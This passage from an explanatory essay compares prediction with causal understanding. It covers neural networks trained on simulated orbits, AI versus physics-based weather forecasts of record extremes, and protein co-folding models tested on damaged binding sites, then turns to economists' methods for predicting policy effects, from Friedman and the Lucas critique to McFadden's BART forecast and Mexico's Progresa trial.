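where L, p and q are three numbers that differ from planet to planet. Three sightings are enough to calculate them. Kepler's other two laws give the timing. The line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when it is closer. The square of the time it takes to go round, T, is proportional to the cube of a, half the length of the ellipse. In years and earth–sun distances, T²/a³ is 1 for every planet.

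Isaac Newton's law gives the force between the sun and a planet at each moment:

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the sun's. A planet needs a force of 4π²m₁r/T² to stay on a circle of radius r. Setting the two equal gives T² = 4π²r³/(Gm₂), which is Kepler's third law for a circle, with an explanation of the constant. It depends on the mass of the body in the middle. For Io, a moon of Jupiter, T²/a³ is about 1,047, because Jupiter has 1/1,047 of the sun's mass.

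Kepler's laws and Newton's law also give different predictions for the intervention from the last section, doubling the sun's mass. Kepler's laws do not mention mass, so an astronomer who knew only these laws would expect no change. By Newton's law, the earth would be moving too slowly to keep its present orbit under the stronger pull. It would move into a smaller, elongated ellipse. At its closest, it would be a third of its present distance from the sun, and a year would last 141 days.

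### Ten million simulated solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts positions well also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They used that law to simulate 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so each position became a pair of tokens, like words in a text. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next token. It had 109 million adjustable weights and was trained on 20 billion tokens.

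The model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems kept out of the training data. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it was last seen.

Vafa and colleagues then tested what the network had learned besides positions. When data are too few to single out one function, every learning method still favours some functions over others, and this tendency is its *inductive bias*. A physicist told that the force on a planet was 36 units at distance 1 will fill in 9 units at distance 2 and 4 units at distance 3, because she assumes an inverse-square law. To give the network a similar exercise, the researchers *fine-tuned* it, meaning they continued its training on a small new data set, with forces instead of positions as the answers. They then looked at the forces it predicted for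 the remaining cases.

The researchers first gave the network the true force at 1% of the positions in our own solar system. It predicted the remaining forces poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they had the network predict only the strength of the force, then ran a *symbolic regression*, a program that searches for a formula matching a set of numbers, on its predictions. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got a different formula each time.

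| Sample | Formula that best matched the network's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |

The network was probably not applying these formulas as laws. The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 leave out distance and can only give values between 0.54 and 1, whatever the masses. In the simulations, distance alone changes the true force by a factor of almost 20,000 between the smallest and largest orbits. The search program probably returned these formulas because it could find no pattern. The result still shows that the predicted forces did not follow Newton's law, or any other simple law that held across the samples.

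To check that the exercise was possible, Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. The method estimated each force from the two most similar cases with known forces, and symbolic regression on these estimates returned Newton's law for all five samples.

The comparison model had a large advantage because it was given the masses. No network could have worked out a planet's mass, m₁, from the positions, because m₁ cancels out of the equation of motion and the simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another. But the fine-tuning data included the true force at two moments from every test system, which is enough to calculate Gm₁m₂. The force within each system then depends only on the distance, so the missing mass can't explain the network's failure.

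In a second test, which did not depend on forces, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small data sets whose answers were simple functions of an orbit's state, meaning the masses and the planet's position and velocity. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each data set. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

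Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why this happens. Networks trained on the moves of 20 million games chose a legal next move at least 99% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned such a network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board, but that board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Training on next moves rewards a network only for tracking what affects the next move. Similarly, a network can predict the next positions along an ellipse without calculating a force.

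Vafa and colleagues also gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the orbits of five planets with ten force values each, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' guesses for the other values were poor. The test was small, and much stronger models have since replaced these three. It also didn't measure whether the models knew Newton's law, because a language model can know the law from textbooks and still fail to recognise it in a column of numbers.

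### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the transformer had failed and changed three things about its training.

Liu and colleagues first changed the inputs, giving their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's team had cut the coordinates into 7,000 bins, so neighbouring bins began as unrelated symbols, and the network had to learn from the data which ones were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the network trained on these bins with a *linear probe*, a linear regression that estimates a quantity from the numbers inside a network. The probe recovered the true coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate distances, let alone forces.

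A network that feeds its own predictions back in as inputs accumulates errors, and with ordinary numbers the predicted planet often crashed into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this by teaching the network to handle slightly wrong inputs. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 worked best, for orbits whose half-length ranged from 0.5 to 2. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data tried.

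The network now predicted well, but it behaved like Kepler. The third change was to its *context length*, the number of past positions it could use. Linear probes for the force and for the size and shape of the ellipse gave these results:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

A formula shows why two positions push a network towards forces. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

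next position = 2 × current position − previous position − GM Δt² × current position / r³

In the units Liu and colleagues used, GM is 1 and Δt is 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circle of radius 1 is now at (1, 0) and was previously at (0.9801, −0.1987). The first two terms continue its motion in a straight line to (1.0199, 0.1987). The last term, the pull of the sun, brings it back to (0.9799, 0.1987), almost exactly its true next position of (0.9801, 0.1987). Fitting an ellipse takes three positions, so a network given only two has to calculate something like this last term.

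The changes differ in how much physics they supply by hand. Ordinary numbers and noisy training are general techniques that contain nothing about gravity. The limit of two positions builds in the physical knowledge that a body's position and velocity are enough to determine its future, which Newton had to discover. It does not build in the inverse-square law, which the network learned from the data. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 project that supplied more physics by building Newton's laws of motion into a network, which then recovered his law of gravity.

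Liu and colleagues also made the problem easier by giving every sun the same mass. Two positions aren't enough to determine a sun's mass, so the two-position method would fail on the data from Vafa's team, whose suns ranged from half to five times the mass of ours. Measuring the sun's pull would require a third position. The Newtonian network had learned how planets move around suns of one particular mass, and its answers would be wrong if that mass were doubled.

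The two teams used different tests, so the second result does not overturn the first. A linear probe shows that information about the force is present in the network, but not that the network would use it on a new task, which is what Vafa's team tested. Researchers must also know to look for force before they can probe for it, a limitation that Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

The Keplerian network predicted better because the inputs were noisy, and a curve fitted to a hundred positions averages out errors that a calculation from two positions passes on. An analyst who picked the network with the lowest error would therefore have picked the one further from Newton's law. The kiosk owner's wrong model also predicted better than the true one.

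### Record-breaking weather

Liu and colleagues speculate that a model must capture the mechanism to be reliable far outside its training data. Weather forecasting is a practical test. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs HRES, a model that solves physical equations for the atmosphere. Since about 2022, neural networks trained on decades of past weather have rivalled or beaten HRES on standard accuracy scores, and they run in minutes on a single chip instead of a supercomputer.

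Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared the physics-based model HRES with the neural networks GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, each a local record for that month since 1979. Across all 2020 weather, every network except Pangu-Weather had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most forecast ranges, and all three had smaller wind errors. On the records, HRES did better than all three at nearly every range. The networks' errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as though their forecasts had a soft ceiling. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks had a structural problem with extrapolation.

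Other researchers objected that the comparison was unfair because a network trained on squared error forecasts the conditional average. If tomorrow is equally likely to bring 36 or 42 degrees and the local record is 40, the network will forecast 39. It will therefore not forecast a record, and it will be 3 degrees too low if one occurs, even if it has learned the atmosphere perfectly. HRES is a single simulation of one possible future, so it can forecast 42. Scoring only the days when a record fell adds another distortion, because forecasting 42 every day would earn a perfect score. To account for this second problem, Zhang and colleagues also scored the days on which the forecast itself exceeded a record, and HRES was still more accurate.

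*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used the same three networks but converted every model's forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical method before scoring them. The networks, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including for record-breaking events.

Newer networks produce an *ensemble*, a set of possible futures instead of one average. Physics World (2026) reported that Zhang and his teammate Sebastian Engelke suspected these would have similar trouble. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found the opposite for heat. They compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. For forecasts of records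 three days ahead, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome was 24% smaller for WeatherNext 2 and 21% smaller for WeatherGen. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every future in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

When Wessel and colleagues corrected the physics model's output with a simple regression on earlier forecasts, it missed only 9% to 16% of records entirely, but its probabilities were still worse than those of the AI ensembles.

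The ranking also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Thermometers don't cover the whole map, so researchers use reconstructions of the weather, and two standard ones differ on which temperatures were records. One contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI ensembles clearly won when scored against one reconstruction and had mixed results against the other. At 5,778 weather stations, they won by a smaller margin.

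In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind. All four beat the physics ensemble at forecasting temperature records two days ahead, by 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. Their advantage shrank at longer ranges. Three also beat the physics ensemble on wind records, by 16% to 19%, but the smallest, GenCast-mini, was 29% worse. The advantage on heat persisted even when temperatures far exceeded the old records, although the furthest threshold had only 28 cases.

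The way some of the models did better on heat makes the result less impressive. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain in two-day forecasts came from occasions when no record fell and the physics ensemble had given one a higher probability than WeatherNext 2 had. When a record did fall, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were about 3% worse than the physics ensemble's. Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020. The temperature ranking reversed when they changed the reconstruction used to measure errors, but HRES still had smaller errors on observed wind records.

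Learned models now appear able to forecast some unprecedented weather, at least record temperatures. That is not good evidence that they have learned the equations of the atmosphere, because a temperature that breaks a local record may be common elsewhere in their global training data. London broke its record in 2022 by reaching 40°C, but the training data contained many 40°C days from other places. Most of these networks also depend on physical models. They train on reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physical model, and they usually start each forecast from conditions that a physical model helped to estimate.

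### Proteins with a ruined binding site

Protein models allow a more direct test, because researchers can change the input in a way that should, according to chemistry, change the answer. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein together with the small molecules that attach to it. Given the location where the molecule binds to the protein, it places the molecule correctly in over 93% of cases on a standard benchmark, compared with about 60% for AutoDock Vina, a traditional physics-based program.

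Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on CDK2, a protein that binds the molecule ATP. ATP is strongly negatively charged, and positively charged parts of the binding site help hold it. The researchers replaced every part of the site that touches ATP with glycine, the smallest building block of proteins, which removes nearly all of that attraction. All four models still put ATP in the same place. The researchers then filled the site with eleven bulky rings that leave no room for ATP. The predicted positions changed somewhat but stayed close to the original site, and some predictions had overlapping atoms.

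CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so the team repeated the tests on a protein and drug-like molecule that were not. Three of the four models predicted the original complex correctly and hardly moved the molecule after any of the changes. The team then damaged the binding sites in a standard set of 285 complexes. AlphaFold 3 kept the molecule in the same position in more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly, whichever way the site was damaged.

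Nobody made the damaged proteins in a laboratory, so the expected answers come from chemical reasoning. This reasoning is strong where eleven rings occupy the site. The models also have to place the molecule somewhere, so a low confidence score is the only possible indication that it doesn't bind. But many of the wrong placements had high confidence scores.

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, found something similar for the shape of the protein itself. They replaced up to 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins, choosing substitutions that should do the most damage. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold, on average, for single-chain proteins. ESMFold, which does not compare a protein with its evolutionary relatives, changed its predictions after far fewer replacements,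 though nobody knows whether the new shapes were right.

A likely explanation is that AlphaFold 3 relies on a real association. Natural proteins that differ in 40% of their amino acids usually fold alike, because natural selection removes most changes that ruin a protein. The training data contain many related proteins that work and hardly any that don't, just as the pneumonia records contained no asthmatics who had been sent home. A researcher can rely on this association to predict the shape of a natural protein, but should be much more careful when predicting the effect of a damaging mutation, because that is a question about an intervention.

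### What AI had contributed to physics by late 2026

Fitted models have helped physicists for years, mainly by sifting huge amounts of data. They also make predictions that later measurements confirm. Weather-forecasting networks do so every day, and AlphaFold 2 did so in a competition in which teams predict protein shapes before seeing the experimental results. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier searches for new molecules that bind to a protein, in which AlphaFold 2's predicted shapes led to about as many molecules, of similar quality, as measured shapes did. These predictions are novel in that nobody knew the answers, but they concern individual cases of a familiar kind, and none revealed a new law or an unexpected phenomenon.

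Physicists also use algorithms to design experiments. The University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments* describes how Mario Krenn, then a student, could not find an arrangement of optical components that would show the quantum effects he wanted. He described the components mathematically and had a program search through combinations, and it found a solution by morning. In several areas of physics, such programs now propose experiments that are expected to give more precise results than human designs. The expectation that a design will work is a derived prediction, because it comes from existing theory that the programmer supplies.

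Language models can derive physical results themselves. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that a Yale-led team re-examined 250 answers marked wrong on physics tests and found a real error in physics in only 12. After the team corrected the tests, the scores of leading models rose from as low as 30% to as high as 94%. *AI agents act as search tool for more efficient collider physics calculations* (Wehlen, 2026) describes algorithms proposed by language models that speed up calculations of particle collisions. In November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*, a news aggregator, listed a paper on quantum gravity by the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, written with heavy use of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its calculation gives a finite result and reproduces a known correction to the entropy of black holes.

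None of these results from language models is a novel prediction that an experiment has confirmed. The collision algorithms use less computation to work out what an accepted theory already implies. The quantum gravity paper's agreement with the known black hole correction is a useful check, but that correction comes from an earlier calculation and nobody has measured it.

Mathematicians don't face this obstacle, because a proof needs no laboratory. Newpost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στη φυσική* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said in November 2026 that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The same article quotes Marcela Carena, executive director of the Perimeter Institute in Canada, who points out that a physical theory can be consistent without describing nature correctly. Experiments also take time. Einstein waited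 three and a half years for the eclipse that tested his theory, and most of the results from language models are only months old.

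## How economists predict the effects of a change

Economists can rarely run the experiments they want, so they have to rely on events as they occur, as astronomers do with eclipses. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, Milton Friedman (1966) argued that this made progress slower than in physics but did not make economics a different kind of science. He said that when a government prints a great deal of money and prices soar, the evidence can be about as convincing as a controlled experiment.

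Friedman gave economics the task of making "correct predictions about the consequences of any change in circumstances". His example was the minimum wage. Most people who argue about it want every worker to earn a living wage. Supporters predict that a legal minimum will raise the pay of the poor without putting many of them out of work, and opponents predict that it will eliminate so many jobs that poverty grows. Friedman thought most disagreements about economic policy came from different predictions like these, so better predictions could in principle settle them.

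Predicting the effect of a change is different from forecasting. Suppose an economist predicts that a new minimum wage will add 0.2 percentage points to unemployment and forecasts a rate of 5.2% for next year. A banking crisis then pushes the rate to 9%. Her forecast was badly wrong, but she may have been right about the law's effect. Forecasts are much easier to check, because official statistics include the actual unemployment rate but not what it would have been without the law.

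Like physicists, Friedman also counted statements about the past as predictions, provided that the economist who made them did not yet know the answer.

### Unrealistic assumptions

Friedman's essay is best known for its claim that a theory should be judged by whether it predicts accurately enough for the purpose at hand, not by the realism of its assumptions. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market, he wrote, would have to include the colour of each trader's eyes. Economists commonly assume that firms maximise their profits, but critics had asked businessmen how they set prices and found that they did not do so to maximise profits. Friedman thought this was about as useful as testing theories of longevity by asking eighty-year-olds how they had lived so long.

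Picchio's *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered* discusses Friedman's example of a theory that each leaf on a tree calculates the position that will catch the most sunlight. Leaves don't calculate anything, but Friedman was willing to use the theory if it correctly predicted where on the tree the leaves would be dense.

In *Economic Methodology*, the economist David Friedman says that his father, Milton Friedman, distinguished between explaining facts you already know, which blind curve fitting can do, and predicting facts you don't. He is replying to the philosopher Roderick Long, who, by his account, took Milton Friedman's approach to mean roughly that only accuracy counts, so a fitted curve would seem to be as good as a theory.

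Friedman wanted economists to deduce facts "not previously known" and then check them, because infinitely many hypotheses fit any given evidence. For example, if a tax of a dollar raises a price by exactly a dollar, the sellers may be competing firms whose costs stay the same however much they sell, or there may be a monopolist who faces a demand curve of a particular shape. Both explanations fit the effect of this tax, but they can lead to different predictions about the next one.

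Hoyningen-Huene (2017), in *Revisiting Friedman's F53*, also rejects the common view that Friedman saw theories only as tools for prediction. He cites a passage in which Friedman wrote that science looks for a simple structure beneath varied appearances. He reads the unrealistic assumptions as "ideal types", the sociologist Max Weber's term for deliberately simplified cases. He also counted 173 expressions in scare quotes in the 41-page essay, which may help explain why people still argue about what Friedman meant.

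Friedman therefore did not recommend curve fitting. But checking a theory against new facts is a weak test if those facts come from the same conditions as the old ones. A fitted curve can pass such a test for years, as one did in the 1960s.

### Inflation and unemployment

Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship called the *Phillips curve* after the economist A. W. Phillips. In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow published a version for the United States and called it a "menu of choice". Many people concluded that a government could get lower unemployment by accepting more inflation.

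An invented economy shows what can go wrong. Suppose the unemployment rate, in per cent, is always

5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

and everybody has expected 2% inflation for years. With 2 in place of expected inflation, the formula becomes 6 − 0.5 × inflation. In years with inflation of 1%, 2% and 3%, unemployment was 5.5%, 5% and 4.5%. An economist who fits a line to these years finds 6 − 0.5 × inflation exactly, and the line also fits every other year she has kept back. She tells the government that 6% inflation would bring unemployment down to 3%.

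The government takes her advice for two years and then gives up. Suppose people expect whatever inflation was the year before.

| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment on the fitted line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| First year | 6% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Second year | 6% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| Back to low inflation | 2% | 6% | 5% | 7% |

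The line's prediction is correct for one year. Once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment is back at 5% and prices are rising three times as fast as before. To keep unemployment at 3%, the government would each year have to push inflation four percentage points above what people expect, to 6%, then 10%, then 14%.

In his presidential address to the American Economic Association, published in 1968, Friedman explained why expectations matter. When the government increases the money supply, people spend more, and prices rise before wages do. Labour becomes cheaper for employers, so they hire more people. Workers still judge their wages by the old prices and think they are better paid than they are. Once they notice that prices have risen, they ask for higher wages, and unemployment returns to its old level. In the recession of 1973–1975, inflation and unemployment rose together, as his argument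 implied they could. Picchio quotes the economists Mankiw and Reis, who call this "one of the greatest successes of out-of-sample forecasting by a macroeconomist".

Picchio argues that Friedman broke his own rule. Friedman's 1953 essay implied that realism about beliefs was irrelevant, yet he attacked the Phillips curve for what it left out about workers' beliefs, even though it had been predicting well. Picchio agrees with the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who compares a theory to a used car. The buyer only cares how the car will drive, but she should still look under the hood, because a test drive won't show her everything that could go wrong.

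Hausman's objection is a good one. Friedman does have a partial defence, which is that the curve had predicted unemployment only in years when people didn't expect high inflation. It had never passed a test on the consequences of lasting inflation, which was what the policy required. But in 1968 an economist could not wait for that test before giving advice, and the way to see the failure coming was to ask what workers believed. (The historian James Forder disputes how naive the economists of the 1960s really were. Friedman himself helped to spread the usual story.)

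### Haavelmo's car

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo had described the general problem much earlier, in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). He imagined measuring how a car's top speed on a flat, dry road depends on the pressure on the gas pedal. If the measurements were very accurate, a driver could use them to hold any speed she liked. But she would learn nothing about how the engine works, and the relation could fail as soon as any part of the car changed. The laws of friction and heat, by contrast, hold for one part of the car whatever happens to the others. Haavelmo called relations like these highly *autonomous*, a term he took from his fellow Norwegian Ragnar Frisch.

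He also explained why economists with good data may still leave out a factor they will need later. The *potential influence* of a factor is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed. Its *factual influence* is how much of the variation in a particular set of data comes from it. In the invented economy, an extra point of expected inflation adds half a point to unemployment, so its potential influence is large. But its factual influence was zero during the years when expectations stayed at 2%, so the economist could leave it out without losing any accuracy for those years. Haavelmo thought most researchers had seen a simpler relation fit the data as well as a theory that looked too complicated, then break down on new data.

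He later made the point at a conference whose proceedings the Pontifical Academy of Sciences published as *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. He said that the link between the past and a new economic regime may be a parameter rather than the expected value of y for a given x. According to a critical reply in the same volume, the right-hand side of an equation such as y = βx can only mean the expected value of y for that x. The invented economy supports Haavelmo, because the parameter stays at 0.5 after the change of policy while the average unemployment that goes with 6% inflation rises from 3% to 5%.

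### Good forecasts and bad advice

By the 1970s, economists were advising governments with large models made up of many fitted equations. Robert Lucas published the best-known criticism of this practice, *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, in 1976. He granted that the models forecast well over short periods, but argued that this was no evidence of their value for choosing policies.

Part of his evidence was that forecasters kept refitting their equations. When an equation's recent predictions had been too high, they lowered its intercept by the average error. The same kind of correction works in the invented economy. In the second year of high inflation, unemployment is two points above the line, so a forecaster adds 2 to the intercept and gets 8 − 0.5 × inflation. For another year of 6% inflation, this predicts 5% unemployment, which is correct. But if the finance minister asks what 10% inflation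 would do, the corrected line gives 3%, so he can make the same mistake again.

Lucas argued that a change in policy will change the equations in an economic model, because those equations summarise people's decisions, and people's best decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. He credited earlier economists, such as Jacob Marschak, with anticipating most of this argument.

One of his examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs $100, the interest rate is 14%, and a machine loses 15% of its value in a year. A firm that buys one, uses it for a year and sells it pays $114 including interest and gets back $85, so a year's use costs $29. Now suppose the government pays a tenth of the price of new machines. If firms expect the credit to be permanent, a new machine costs them $90, a year-old one sells for $76.50, and a year's use costs $26.10.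 If they expect the credit to end within the year, they can buy at $90 and expect to sell for $85 once new machines cost $100 again, so a year's use costs $17.60.

So the same credit reduces the cost by $2.90 or by $11.40, depending on what firms believe. Lucas also considered a credit that lasts one year on average and then disappears for five. Firms then have a reason to delay buying until the credit returns, which makes the difference larger still. He calculated that switching this credit on would have about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent one. When Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effect of an American tax credit introduced in 1962, they treated it as permanent.

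Lucas even gave a reason to doubt the 0.5 in the unemployment formula. A baker who finds that she can charge 4% more than she expected has to guess whether people want more bread or all prices are going up. She should bake more only if people want more bread. In Lucas's model, the share of the surprise that she puts down to her own product is

τ²/(σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If both are 1, she attributes half of the 4% to bread. If the government makes inflation so erratic that σ² rises to 9, she attributes only a tenth of it to bread and hardly changes her output. Erratic inflation therefore weakens the response itself, as well as shifting expectations.

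Robert Lucas concluded that economists can predict the effects of policies that follow a rule people understand, but not the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions. Policy-makers who want to know how citizens will respond therefore have to tell them the rule.

Lucas's argument doesn't show how much the equations shift in practice. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker, changed its policy to bring inflation down. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, tested whether the equations had shifted. He found little evidence of a direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, but a substantial effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. Perhaps bond traders revise their expectations faster than people who negotiate wages. Goutsmedt (2017) quotes Stanley Fischer as saying that practising econometricians "routinely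 make a bow" towards the Lucas critique, and then claim either that it doesn't apply to them or that they have dealt with it. Given Blanchard's result, the first claim is sometimes reasonable, but it needs evidence.

### What a structural model adds

A *structural model* is an economist's attempt to write down the relations that will still hold after the change. Its parameters describe things like people's preferences, the available technology and the limits on what people can afford. In the invented economy, the structural model is the original formula, which includes expected inflation, together with an account of how people form their expectations. An economist who has both can work out the whole table in advance.

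*Econometric Causality* (Heckman, 2023) defines structural parameters as ones that stay the same under some class of interventions, though not necessarily all of them. Its definition does not depend on any particular formula or method of estimation. The 0.5 is structural for a rise in average inflation, but if Lucas is right, it is not structural for a rise in the volatility of inflation. An economist who calls a model structural should therefore be able to name the changes under which its parameters stay the same.

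This lets the economist predict the effects of untried policies. In *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, Heckman (1999) counts the explanation of how to do this among the major contributions of twentieth-century econometrics.

Economists often don't need a full model of everybody's behaviour. Heckman and Urzua, in *Comparing IV with Structural Models*, discuss what they call Marschak's Maxim, which is to choose the method that answers a well-posed economic question with the fewest assumptions. Suppose the ice cream kiosk sells 120 cones a day, minus 20 for every dollar of the price. A cone costs $1 to make, and the council charges a tax of $1 on each. The owner has tried several prices and earned $60 a day at $3, $80 at $4 and $60 at $5. The council then raises the tax to $2. Her old profit figures no longer apply, because a price of $4 will now earn her only $40. But if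 she also recorded how many cones she sold at each price, she can subtract another dollar per cone and find that $4.50 is now best, with a profit of $45.

To predict how a tax will affect her sales, the owner of an ice cream kiosk in a park can use her sales records if she knows that customers respond to the price and not to the tax behind it. She doesn't need a theory of why people like ice cream. If the council allowed a rival kiosk at the other end of the park, her records would not be enough. She would also need to know something like how far people will walk to save fifty cents.

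### Trains that nobody had ridden

Daniel McFadden, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when the San Francisco area was building an electric railway called BART. He describes the project in Access Magazine. Transport planners at the time used *gravity models*, which imitate Newton's formula for gravity. They divided a city into zones and assumed that the number of trips between two zones rises with the size of the zones and falls with the travel time. McFadden thought it was very hard to learn anything useful about a new railway from such a model.

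He modelled individual people instead. Each traveller chooses whichever way of getting to work suits her best, given the cost, the time and her own tastes. Tastes vary and the analyst sees only part of them, so the model gives probabilities. In its standard form, the *multinomial logit*, the probability of choosing an option is

e^V / Σ e^V

where V is a score for the option and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surveys of people who go by car or bus show that each minute of travel lowers the score by 0.05 and each dollar lowers it by 0.5. A car journey of 25 minutes that costs $3 scores −2.75, and a bus journey of 60 minutes that costs $1 scores −3.5. The formula gives the car 68% of travellers and the bus 32%.

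In this model a train is a combination of minutes and dollars, so the analyst can score it before the line is built. A train that takes 45 minutes and costs $2.50 scores −3.5 and would attract 24% of travellers. At a fare of $4, its share would fall to 13%. The weights on minutes and dollars describe people's preferences, and the prediction depends on those preferences staying the same once the trains are running.

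McFadden's team surveyed commuters before BART was running and interviewed the same people again in 1975. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden's team predicted 6.3%, and the actual figure was 6.2%. BART also overestimated its total ridership, forecasting 258,500 riders in 1975 when the actual number was 131,400 (Access Magazine, 2016).

This was an impressive result, because the team made its forecast before the answer was known and disagreed sharply with the official figure. But McFadden says they were partly "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus, so some of their errors must have cancelled out. The logit formula may be partly responsible for the error about buses. In the invented example, the new train takes 24% of both car users and bus users, but a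 real train probably appeals more to people who already use public transport. The official forecast was also easy to beat, since McFadden says it partly reflected BART's enthusiasm for its own system. Having a good method available did not ensure that forecasters used it well, or at all, and few later forecasts for railways in other American cities came close to the actual numbers.

### A school subsidy in Mexico

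A more demanding test is to compare a structural model's predictions with the results of a randomised trial. In 1997 the Mexican government began a programme called Progresa, which paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. To evaluate it, officials randomly assigned 320 villages to join early and 186 to join later.

In 2006 the economists Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin published a model of how parents decide each year whether to have another child and which of their children to send to school. They estimated it using only data from before the payments began, then compared its predictions of the payments' effects with the effects measured in the trial.

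Economists can estimate the effect of a school payment from families who never received one, because a child who goes to school gives up a wage. Suppose a family has a weekly income of 100 pesos and a child who could earn 30. The family has 130 pesos if the child works and 100 if the child goes to school. A payment of 20 for attending school would raise the 100 to 120. Another family, with no payment, has an income of 120 and a child who could earn 10. It also has 130 if the child works and 120 if the child goes to school. If the two families have the same preferences, they should make the same choice, so the second family's behaviour is evidence of what the first would do if offered the payment.

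A family with income y, a child's wage of w and a payment of b faces the same choice as a family that receives no payment but has income y + b and a child's wage of w − b. Economists could therefore use differences in children's wages to predict the effects of the payments before anyone had received them. This works only if places where children earn little are otherwise like places where they earn more, and if parents treat the government's money like any other income.

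Todd and Wolpin found that the predicted effects tracked the experimental ones. They then used the model to compare payment schedules that the government had never tried, which the trial could not do. In the model, one of these schedules raised average schooling by more than the existing schedule at a similar cost.

The agreement with the trial supports the model, but the prediction was less risky than McFadden's. The effects were use-novel but not temporally novel, since the trial's results had been public for several years. Outsiders cannot tell whether knowing the results influenced any of the many choices made in building the model. The trial also did not test the better schedule.

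### Assumptions that people dispute

A structural model is only as good as its assumptions, and economists often disagree about them. With the minimum wage, most economists would start by assuming that employers buy less labour when it costs more. But David Friedman describes a case in which a higher minimum wage creates jobs, an argument he found in an article by David Card and Alan Krueger and later learned was older.

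Suppose a town has only one employer of unskilled labour, who pays all her workers the same wage. She must pay $10 an hour to attract ten workers and $11 to attract eleven. Ten workers cost her $100 an hour and eleven cost $121, so the eleventh adds $21. If each worker brings in $20 an hour, she stops at ten. With a legal minimum of $11, she has to pay $11 whether she hires ten people or eleven, so the eleventh adds only $11 and she hires him. David Friedman doubts that this describes America today, but theory alone isn't enough to determine whether a particular town is like this one.

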